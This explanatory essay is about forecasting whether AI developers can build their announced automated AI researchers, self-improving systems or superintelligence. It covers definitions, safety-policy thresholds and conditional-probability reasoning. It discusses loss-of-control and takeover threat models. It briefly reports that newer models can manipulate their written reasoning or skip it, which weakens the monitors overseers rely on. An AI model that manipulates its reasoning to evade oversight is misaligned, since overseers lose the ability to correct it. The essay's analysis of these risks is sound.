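# Forecasting whether an AI developer can achieve the dangerous goals it has announced

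## What developers say they will build, and what "achievable" means

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and several have announced goals for systems that do not exist yet. OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) wants an AI that carries out AI research. Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google DeepMind and Meta talk about systems that improve themselves, or that match or outdo people at nearly all mental work. Many researchers, including some at these companies, think such systems could do enormous harm, so it matters whether the developers can succeed, and how soon. The answer depends on what each developer has promised and on which of several meanings "achievable" has.

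### The announced goals

OpenAI has set the firmest date for its goal. In a livestream in October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. In September 2026, the company said it had met the interim goal, by its own measurements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) now describes the larger goal as "an automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision". It would work on advancing deep learning, the technique behind all the leading systems, and alignment, which means making AI systems follow human intentions.

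Altman made a bigger claim at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, where he said that OpenAI may be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence*. He added that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. He hedged both claims with "may" or "could", and "early versions" could cover a wide range of systems.

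Anthropic has said what it is working toward but not when it expects to get there. Its *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, lays out the company's history in stages and ends with one called "Closing the loop", dated "20XX?", in which AI agents build and train new models themselves. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the registration document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public that closing the loop is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy that concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this decision on what it expects from future models. Anthropic does not think its newest released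 model meets the threshold, though it calls that assessment uncertain.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google's DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, is working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. In October 2026 he expected it within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving" and that AI could soon do AI research on its own, as The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) reported. He gave no date and attached a warning. Smaller companies are pursuing similar goals. The Information lists Recursive Superintelligence, which raised $650 million, and Inherent, which raised $50 million to pursue self-improving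 AI.

A stated ambition is a goal for a future AI system that a developer has announced in public, with or without a date. OpenAI's planned AI researcher and Anthropic's closed loop both fit this definition. Altman's comments on superintelligence, Hassabis's comments on AGI and Wang's post are closer to forecasts, made by people who are spending a great deal of money to make them come true.

### Why it would be dangerous to succeed

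An automated researcher is a concern because it could build a better AI system, which could then do the next round of research, and nobody knows where this process would level off. This is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), but companies use the term differently. Anthropic uses it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and says this has not happened and is not inevitable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 uses it for any process "by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". Both companies say AI is already speeding up AI development in this way. OpenAI calls the stronger version "full RSI".

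People fear full RSI because safety work may not speed up along with everything else. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the worry as an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems quickly exceed anyone's ability to control them. OpenAI concedes that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. It replies that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research. That may be true, but it only helps if the safety research is done before the systems that need it are built.

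Superintelligence is the more extreme goal. A petition from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants to halt its development, defines it as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describes two ways this could end badly. The developers may fail to control what they have made, or they may control it and give a tiny number of people the greatest concentration of power in history. The physicist Max Tegmark puts the chance of losing control in the next few decades at "way above 50%" if the race to build such systems goes entirely unchecked.

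Hassabis's AGI would only match human abilities, but those include doing AI research. A system with all of them could do the work of OpenAI's automated researcher, and a company could run many copies of it at once.

### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which are set by training. In the first stage, called pretraining, the network predicts each next token, or fragment, in an enormous body of text and code. After each batch of predictions, a procedure shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved them.

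Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Performance can improve abruptly. In DeepMind's early work on the video game Breakout, the system was poor after 100 games, as good as any human after 300 and superhuman after 500. No programmer wrote those skills in, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls modern AI "grown more than designed". A forecaster therefore has no blueprint to inspect, and a developer finds out what a model can do by training and testing it.

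Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for estimating it is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. Pretraining a network with one trillion parameters, all active on each of 20 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, which is why forecasts of AI capabilities include chip orders and share sales.

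A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Altman supported his superintelligence claim with a benchmark called First Proof. He said an OpenAI model solved seven of its ten research-level mathematics problems, none of which had a published proof. Ten problems is a small sample and mathematics is a small part of "all cognitive tasks", but a benchmark at least produces a specific score that other people can dispute.

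An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools. For example, it writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, for minutes or hours, without waiting for a person's next instruction. The automated researcher would be one such agent or a large group of them.

### Four meanings of "achievable"

People who say that OpenAI "can't" build an automated researcher rarely mean that no machine could ever do the job. Human brains do AI research, and brains are physical systems, so some physical system can do it. There is no living example of superintelligence, although machines already beat every human at Go. Even sceptics tend to argue about how long the work will take. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, for example, told CBS News that AI needs years, if not decades, to match human skills comprehensively.

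A more serious doubt is whether known methods can produce what developers have announced. At the February summit, Hassabis and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, both questioned whether current architectures could reach AGI. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Hassabis said that models do not keep learning from new experience, lose track of information over long tasks, and reason inconsistently. OpenAI's researchers supply some evidence on the narrower goal of building an AI researcher. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, they credited every core idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers described ideas that they had developed in conversation with the company's coding agent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).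 Researchers working on the later training stages still credited people with every idea they named. Existing methods have therefore produced a system that helps with ideas in one area, but it is unclear whether extending those methods would produce an AI researcher.

A developer that lacks an idea it needs may still find it in time to achieve its goal. Hassabis lists the gaps but expects AGI within three years, so he evidently thinks somebody will fill them.

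Whether a goal is achievable also depends on whether the particular developer can get the resources it needs. Anthropic's finances are unusually visible because of its share sale. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic expected about $84.6 billion from the sale and a private placement. Together with the $131 billion that Mowshowitz counts as already in hand, that would cover three years of payments at that rate without any revenue from customers. The rate may well rise, but if the sale raises what Anthropic expects, lack of money looks unlikely to stop the company before 2028. Inherent could be in a quite different position, since Anthropic's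 payments for that one year are about 1,400 times what Inherent raised. Nobody knows how much compute an automated researcher needs, so a large budget shows only that a developer can afford to try to build one.

The last meaning adds a date, and opinions about it change fastest. In December 2025 Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away. By May 2026 he was saying around 2030, and by October, 2028 or 2029. His date could move several years earlier without any change in his view of whether AGI is possible.

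A system is technically achievable, in the full sense, when a given developer can build it by a given date with resources it can get, whether or not the developer should. Someone who says only that a system is achievable may be addressing just the easiest part of that definition.

### Reading a forecast over dates

A careful forecaster gives a range of dates with probabilities attached. To use invented numbers, a forecaster might give OpenAI's automated researcher a 10% chance of existing by the end of 2027 (the 10th percentile), a 50% chance by mid-2030 (the median) and a 90% chance by 2045 (the 90th percentile). The remaining 10% covers later dates and the possibility that it is never built. The range extends further after the median than before it, which is normal because the event cannot happen in the past but can be delayed almost without limit.

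She expects OpenAI to miss March 2028, but her median alone doesn't show how likely success is. A straight line between her first two dates puts the chance of success by the end of that month at about 14%, which is a lot for a dangerous system.

Her 14% could be the average of two cases she considers equally likely. If known methods are enough, she gives OpenAI a 25% chance of meeting the date, and if the job needs a new idea, she gives it a 3% chance.

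(0.5 × 0.25) + (0.5 × 0.03) = 0.14

If she then became certain that known methods suffice, her forecast would rise only to 25%, because the schedule would still be tight. The public debate over architectures matters to her, but resolving it in favor of known methods would not settle the question about 2028.

Executives seldom attach probabilities to their forecasts. Hassabis's "two to three years", for example, could be an 80% range or a rough guess at the median.

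### Building a system and controlling it

OpenAI says that its researcher will be able to do AI research, and that it will do so safely and under human supervision. The company is much more confident of the first claim. It writes that it does not yet know how to get safely "all the way to aligned, full RSI". Pachocki is blunter. In a passage that Kahn quotes, he says the core challenge is keeping people involved along the way, rather than "getting there" itself. He also reports that one of the main tools for supervision is becoming less reliable. Developers read a model's written reasoning to monitor its behavior, but newer models can manipulate that reasoning, or sometimes finish complex tasks without writing any.

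The danger may arise even if only the first claim comes true. Suppose the forecaster's 14% is the chance that a capable researcher exists by March 2028, and that she gives even odds that supervision works if it does. OpenAI then has a 7% chance of meeting its goal as written and a 7% chance of building the researcher but being unable to supervise it. On a strict reading, the second outcome counts as a missed goal, so someone who bet against OpenAI would win the bet even in this worst case.

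The two claims affect each other. Human supervision currently helps AI agents complete tasks. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had involved at least one human intervention. An AI researcher that works "under human supervision" is therefore easier to build than one that works alone, because people can help when it gets stuck. Weak supervision can also slow development. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck on progress, and OpenAI promises to slow or stop when it cannot safeguard a system. Slowing or stopping would be a choice, so a forecast has to treat it separately from what the company is able to do.

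### Capability and intention

Security analysts commonly split a threat into capability and intention. A country with missiles worries its neighbours less if it has no quarrel with them. Intention is usually harder to establish, because people who plan something dangerous tend to keep quiet about it, but AI developers publish their intentions on company blogs.

The companies' stated intention is only to build. None of them says it wants to cause harm, and Anthropic's chief executive has written at length about avoiding it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) finds it "deeply unclear" whether human institutions are mature enough for the power that is coming. But a system built without malice can still cause an accident or be misused by someone else.

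Even what the developers intend to build is partly unclear. OpenAI wants the automated researcher by March 2028, yet it asked readers of its November update not to take its reporting as "an intention to pursue full RSI". Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, but Mowshowitz interprets the share filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. Critics consider the question of intent settled. On 18 November the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the superintelligence petition, published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The critics have a good case about the general direction, since companies do not commit $900 billion to a project they are lukewarm about, but how far each company would go is less certain.

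The announcements are much weaker evidence about capability. A developer sees its unreleased models before anyone else, so its optimism may be well founded, and the record of past announcements offers some check on that. But executives also speak to investors, recruits and governments. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the technology more seriously. That is a respectable motive, but an executive who had it would say the same things whether AGI were three years away or ten.

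## Turning the ambition into a claim that can be checked

Before anyone can forecast whether OpenAI will build an "automated AI researcher", somebody has to decide what would count as one. This step needs care because changing the wording of the definition can move a forecast by decades.

### How far wording can move a forecast

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues (Grace et al., *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Some respondents forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when "full automation of labour" would arrive, meaning that for any occupation, somebody could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first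 by 2047 and the second by 2116.

These two forecasts make very little sense together. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation, and full automation should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence. The respondents put it 69 years later, in 2116 rather than 2047. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both groups were instructed to consider only what would be feasible. Part of the cause may be that the group asked about full automation first gave dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The dates are old now, but quoting 2047 as "what AI researchers expect" leaves out the much later date from the same survey.

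Metaculus, a website where people forecast public questions, makes its questions about general AI less vague by listing tests that a single system must pass. A "weakly general" AI must hold a convincing text conversation, resolve ambiguous pronouns with 90% accuracy, score in the top quarter on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The "first general" AI must pass as human during two hours of questioning by judges trying to identify the machine, assemble a model car, average 90% on a broad exam of academic subjects, and solve 90% of programming problems in a test set on the first attempt. Forecasters on the site have generally expected the second system to arrive several years after the first.

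Anyone can check these tests, but they can fail to measure what people care about. A data centre full of AI systems that excel at AI research would fail the second list's model car test if it had no robot arm. It might fail the first list too, since developers have little commercial reason to teach their flagship models *Montezuma's Revenge*. A forecaster worried about automated AI research would do better to write a question about AI research.

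### Six choices for the automated researcher

A good forecast question is clear enough that people who disagree about the forecast will later agree on the outcome. For a claim about an AI agent, this usually means specifying the task, the success rate, the human help allowed, the cost, the date and who will judge the result.

The claim should name a specific task because "AI research" covers jobs of very different difficulty. In its November update, OpenAI reported that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. In broader categories, the success rates from August to October were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now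 complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

The average success rate on such jobs depends heavily on the mix. Suppose researchers give their agents equal numbers of monitoring jobs and serving-code jobs, and the overall success rate is 52%. If they later make three quarters of the jobs monitoring, the rate rises to about 66%, even though the agents have not improved. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers choose to delegate may explain part of the improvement it measured this year. A fixed list of tasks, drawn up in advance, would remove this problem.

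The claim needs a success rate because "can do" has no natural cut-off. A system that completes one month-long project in ten can, in a sense, do month-long projects, and it might be useful if its failures do little harm and are easy to spot. The claim also needs to specify how much human help the system gets, since "human supervision" could mean that a person chooses the question and then leaves, answers the agent's queries once a week, or rescues it every afternoon.

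People often leave the cost out of the claim. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. At the higher rate, 250 days of use would cost $5.75 million. A developer might pay that to prove that an automated researcher is possible, but it could not afford to run a hundred thousand of them. Much of the danger comes from running many copies, so a forecaster should probably include a maximum cost in the claim.

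The question should specify whether the system must be built, announced or released by the date, since a system may exist inside a company for months before the company announces or releases it. The judge may be the developer, an outside evaluator or a panel, and the question should also specify what happens if the developer refuses the judge access. If a refusal counts as "no", a secretive company could build the system and still be recorded as having failed.

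OpenAI's published goal leaves most of these choices open. The goal is fairly modest: a researcher that works under human supervision. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reports a more ambitious version, a full multi-agent research system by 2028. Pachocki described it to Heaven as a whole research lab in a data centre, with systems that work coherently for as long as they need to. The table states each version as a checkable claim, with invented figures where OpenAI has given none.

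| | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A one-month project that a person has specified | A one-year research programme, including the choice of questions |
| Success rate | One project in two | Four programmes in five |
| Human help | Weekly guidance | Approval of the budget and a safety review |
| Cost | No limit | No more than a human team |
| Date | Exists inside OpenAI by 31 March 2028 | Exists inside OpenAI by 31 March 2028 |
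| Judge | OpenAI | An outside evaluator with access to the system and its logs |

A rough calculation shows how far apart the loose and strict readings are. A month of work is about 160 hours and a year about 2,000, a factor of 12.5. Suppose that requiring an agent to succeed four times in five, instead of one in two, cuts the length of the tasks it can manage by a factor of five. At a one-in-two success rate, the strict system would then have to manage tasks about 62 times as long as the loose one, which is six doublings. If that length doubles every six months, the strict system arrives three years after the loose one, in 2031 if OpenAI only just meets its deadline on the loose reading. The calculation leaves out the reduced human help and the cost limit, both of which would probably lengthen the gap.

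### The research intern, a claim that has come due

Nobody settled these choices in advance for OpenAI's interim goal. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had its "automated research intern". By the company's definition, an intern works "under human direction" on clearly specified research problems, some of which would keep an experienced person busy for a few days.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. That criticism is fair, but OpenAI did not invent the whole definition at the last minute. Heaven had reported in March that the intern would handle tasks of a few days. He also reported that it would be "autonomous", whereas in September OpenAI wrote of "human direction". The two descriptions are compatible if direction only means assigning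 the tasks. If it includes correcting the agent during a task, OpenAI ended up with an easier target than the one Heaven described.

People probably corrected the agents a good deal, since they had stepped in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. This is the only share OpenAI stated in words, and it covers tasks of at most one working day, well short of the "few days" in the definition. OpenAI observed that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so the share was probably higher for longer tasks.

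Much of the other evidence concerned how heavily researchers used the agents. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly points out that this figure reflects how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that runs for eight hours without making progress still adds a full workday to the total.

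Success rates are better evidence, and OpenAI measured them. It used an AI classifier to review sessions, decide whether the agent had succeeded, and sort tasks by how long a person would have needed. It excluded sessions whose outcome was uncertain. This is a reasonable way to review a huge number of sessions, but excluding the uncertain ones could inflate the success rates if they were more often failures. Outsiders could not test for that because the tasks and session records are private. They also could not re-estimate the human working times, check the classifier's verdicts against an expert's, or give the same agents new tasks.

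The November figures show more clearly what the intern can do alone. In October, agents completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, up from 13% in March. If the target required a 50% success rate without help, OpenAI would have missed it even on these tasks, which are shorter than the ones it promised. It might have met the target if help were allowed. OpenAI has not reported what share of October's successes were unaided, but if it was still half, the total success rate would have been about 70%.

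So OpenAI probably does have a research intern by its own definition. That definition allows human direction and sets no minimum success rate, so it would have been hard to fall short of it by September. The goal for March 2028 currently has the same weakness, but there is still time to fix it.

### A ladder of milestones

Forecasters outside the companies have written stricter definitions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Kokotajlo, orders its milestones from automated programming to superintelligence.

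The first rung is the Automated Coder. A developer has one when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The test is clever because nobody has to list every programming task or decide what counts as doing it well. In its November update, OpenAI reported a similar survey question, which asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The trade was hypothetical, 40% is far less than every engineer, and "headcount" includes people who do more than write code, but the answer suggests that the first rung is no longer remote.

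The next rung is the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that can take over AI research from people. This is a big step because researchers also decide which experiments should get scarce compute, and OpenAI's staff told the company that agents still lack "research taste", the judgement needed for such decisions. The strict reading of OpenAI's 2028 goal belongs near this rung. The loose reading does not clearly match any rung, because a system could complete specified projects with weekly guidance while the company still badly needed its engineers.

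The AI Futures Project places a Superintelligent AI Researcher higher on the scale. It surpasses the company's best human researcher by twice as much as that researcher surpasses the median one. Top-Expert-Dominating AI matches or exceeds top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including those in law and medicine as well as machine learning. Artificial superintelligence, the highest level, surpasses the best humans by twice as much as they surpass the typical professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

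The upper rungs are hard to check because there is no agreed scale for measuring a researcher's lead over colleagues, or for telling when that lead has been doubled. These rungs still help a forecaster by separating goals that executives conflate. For example, Altman's "early versions of true superintelligence" could mean almost any rung from the second upward.

The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, published in 2025, included compute and speed in its definition of a "superhuman coder". Using 5% of its compute, a company had to be able to run 30 times as many agents as it had human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company could reach the group's current first milestone well before it met that standard, so forecasts for the two are not interchangeable, even though both sound like "AI can do the coding".

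### Thresholds in the companies' safety policies

Developers have also written claims of this kind in their safety policies, though for a different purpose. The policies define capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) sets two such levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research and development. OpenAI accepts as a sign of this either an agent that is superhuman as a research scientist or a generational improvement in models, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for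 several months. At Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The High and Critical levels are far apart. High describes a good assistant, with people still running the research. The first sign of Critical resembles the Superhuman AI Researcher on the AI Futures ladder. The second sign is easier to measure, but nobody can confirm several months of accelerated progress until those months have passed.

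OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, rated none of the GPT-5.6 models High for self-improvement. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, covers two models, Astra and the cheaper Sol. OpenAI rated Astra High and Sol below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the card, in which OpenAI calls Astra "our first externally released model to meet the High threshold". This wording leaves open whether an unreleased model met the threshold earlier.

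OpenAI based the rating partly on five tests. In the two initial tests, a model has to diagnose failed research experiments from their code and logs, and write small programs that speed up calculations on an OpenAI chip. In the three secondary tests, it has to cut the time needed to train a small language model, improve an already trained model within a fixed budget, and build prediction systems using data from machine-learning competitions. All five tasks could plausibly be part of a research engineer's job, but none directly measures whether a team gets as much from Astra as it would from a mid-career engineer. Mowshowitz thinks the tests are too few to assess the model very well by themselves, but good enough when combined with experience using it inside the company.

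OpenAI also asked its researchers a question close to the threshold question. Infobae reported that 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. This supports the High rating, but the sample is small, and people may prefer an AI to a colleague because it is always available and can be interrupted at any time, rather than because it helps them get more research done.

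The ratings of Astra and Sol show how much a threshold can exaggerate a small gap. Only one of them is rated High, but they score very close together on OpenAI's own capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, though they differ substantially on other tests. A forecast of when OpenAI will first rate a model Critical will be just as sensitive to where the company sets the threshold, which may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was already rewriting the framework in August 2026. A forecast about a threshold should therefore name the version of the policy it uses.

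Anthropic set different thresholds for AI research in the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The lower one was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works only remotely. The higher one was a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", which counts better algorithms as well as more compute. Anthropic defined that acceleration as fitting two average years of progress from the period between early 2018 and early 2024 into one year. Because such progress compounds, doubling the pace means squaring the yearly growth factor. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year in the earlier period, a model would have to raise that to a hundredfold a year to meet the threshold.

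The threshold that Anthropic told investors it had met in November also concerns a doubled pace of progress. OpenAI's High depends instead on how much help researchers get. A company could give every researcher an excellent assistant and still see progress rise by only a third, because experiments have to wait for chips. So the reports that OpenAI's model is High and that Anthropic has met its AI research threshold, which came within about a week of each other, describe different things. Anthropic's 2025 definition already covered projected as well as observed acceleration, and its November decision also rested on a forecast.

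The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to make that kind of forecast. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the signatories, but Meta declined to sign. Each signatory must define tiers of systemic risk and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys and on estimates made jointly with other developers. It must also give a justification that includes the uncertainties and assumptions behind the estimate. Because each company writes its own tiers, two signatories could give the same date for quite different systems. Signatories must share their tiers, estimates and justifications with the EU's AI Office but need not publish them in full.

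## Timelines that hold only if certain conditions are met

Someone who estimates that OpenAI could have its automated researcher by March 2028 usually assumes that OpenAI keeps trying, that it gets the money, chips and electricity it needs, and that nobody stops it. If a government banned the project in 2027, OpenAI would miss the deadline, but the estimate of what it could have done might still have been right.

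A conditional timeline is a forecast of when a system will exist if named conditions hold. Forecasters need to name the conditions because different evidence bears on each. Power contracts help show whether a developer will get its inputs, and politics helps show whether anyone will intervene, but neither is much evidence of whether an AI can plan a good experiment.

### How the condition gets lost

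The AI Futures Project, which forecasts milestones from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, was unclear for some time about whether its forecasts allowed for government intervention and other non-technical slowdowns. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but its members had hardly thought about the question, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) announced in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the group's forecasts would from then on be conditional on things going "as fast as is technically feasible". They thought this would be more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were. That seems sensible, since people who study AI progress have no special insight into what Congress will do.

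The group published its next update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The full title, which ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", leaves out that condition. The group also calls it incredibly urgent to pause or slow frontier development, so it hopes the condition will not hold.

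Kokotajlo repeated the title's claim in a short public comment, again without the condition, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted him. The magazine added that the feared outcomes are not inevitable. But a reader could easily take that to mean that Kokotajlo might be wrong about the technology, and miss that he also thinks people could choose to prevent what he predicts.

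The group's two wordings also differ. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. That is already slower than "technically feasible", but whether it is a "substantial" slowdown is less obvious. Most people would probably say no, but *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial". If 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the forecasters could claim that their condition failed, while their critics could claim that it held. Forecasters can prevent this dispute by stating in advance how long a delay, and at how many companies, would void the forecast.

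Zvi Mowshowitz states the condition in the same sentence as his forecast, so anyone who quotes the full sentence includes the assumption. He would be surprised but not shocked if "we do nothing to slow down" and still have nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028.

Conditional forecasts are also more useful to decision-makers. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. They recommend asking how the timeline shifts under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios.

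### Removing the condition

Someone who wants to know what will actually happen has to remove the condition. Let C mean that the conditions hold until date T, and read the vertical bar as "given that":

P(goal by T) = P(C) × P(goal by T | C) + P(not C) × P(goal by T | not C)

As a made-up example, suppose a developer has a 70% chance of continuing at full speed until T. Its chance of reaching its goal by then is 50% if it does and 15% if it doesn't.

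0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.395

So a forecaster who thinks the developer has a 50% chance of succeeding at full speed should put the overall chance at about 40%. If she thought full speed was only 40% likely, the overall chance would fall to 29%. Forecasters who agree about the technology can therefore give quite different forecasts if they disagree about how likely full speed is.

People tend to forget the last term because they assume that a slowdown means failure. But the developer might still succeed if the slowdown is short, if it starts after the developer has nearly finished, or if the developer evades it.

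The 50% estimate also depends on what "if nobody slows the developer down" means. We could imagine removing every obstacle and ask how fast the developer could go, or we could look only at the futures in which no slowdown happens. The two approaches give different answers if people are more likely to demand a slowdown when AI is advancing quickly.

Say the forecaster thinks fast and slow technical progress are equally likely. Without obstacles, the developer has an 80% chance of reaching the goal by T if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow, which averages to 50%. She also thinks that fast progress would frighten people, so she gives a slowdown a 50% chance in that case and a 10% chance if progress is slow. The overall chance of no slowdown is still 70%. But most of the futures without a slowdown are ones in which progress was slow and nobody got frightened, so the developer's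 chance of success in those futures is lower than 50%:

(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.41

The formula requires this 41%, and with it the overall forecast drops from 39.5% to 33.5%.

The AI Futures Project forecasts how fast a developer could go without obstacles, so putting its forecasts straight into the formula will probably give too high a number. Alarming progress can itself lead a developer to slow down. OpenAI slowed down in August partly because of preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cyber attack. The forecaster can avoid overestimating by working through the formula separately for fast and slow progress and averaging the results.

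### Multiplying the steps

Forecasters often break a goal into steps and multiply the probabilities. Suppose an automated researcher requires enough money, enough chips and power, a successful training run, agents that stay on task for weeks, and agents that choose good experiments. A forecaster gives each step an 80% chance. The chance that all five succeed is about 33% (0.8⁵) if the steps are independent, but 80% if they all succeed or all fail together.

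The steps usually depend on one another to some degree. A company that can raise money can order chips, a good training run makes both agent abilities more likely, and investors give money to companies whose models work. The forecaster should therefore estimate how likely each step is if the earlier ones have succeeded. She might keep her 80% estimate for raising money, then give 90% to chips and power, 90% to the training run, and 85% to each agent ability. The product is 47%, well above the 33% she got by treating the steps as independent.

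Almost any goal can look unlikely if a forecaster splits it into enough steps. Ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, have only an 11% chance of all succeeding. That estimate may be too low, because some of the steps may not be necessary. On the loose reading of OpenAI's goal, for example, people could choose the experiments, so a system that can't choose them well might still qualify.

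The opposite error is to leave out a step that the goal requires. An automated researcher may also have to keep learning from new experience, an ability Hassabis says current models lack. If the forecaster adds that step and gives it a 60% chance, her 47% falls to 28%. Missing steps are harder to notice than badly multiplied ones because they don't appear in the calculation. Members of the AI Futures Project allow for them by adjusting their model's output by hand. Brendan Halstead cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly because of "unknown unknowns". Eli Lifland worries that the model assumes data will improve at the same pace as algorithms, when it may not. The size of such an adjustment is guesswork, but a forecaster who makes none is in effect claiming that her list of steps is complete.

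Sceptics are more prone to the first error and enthusiasts to the second.

### Money, chips and power

Anthropic's share sale tested the money condition. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), it raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in a stock market listing. Even if the private placement brought in nothing, Anthropic would be only $3.3 billion short of the total it had expected, less than three weeks of its payments for the year to September 2027. Investors were still enthusiastic in November, but that could change before 2028.

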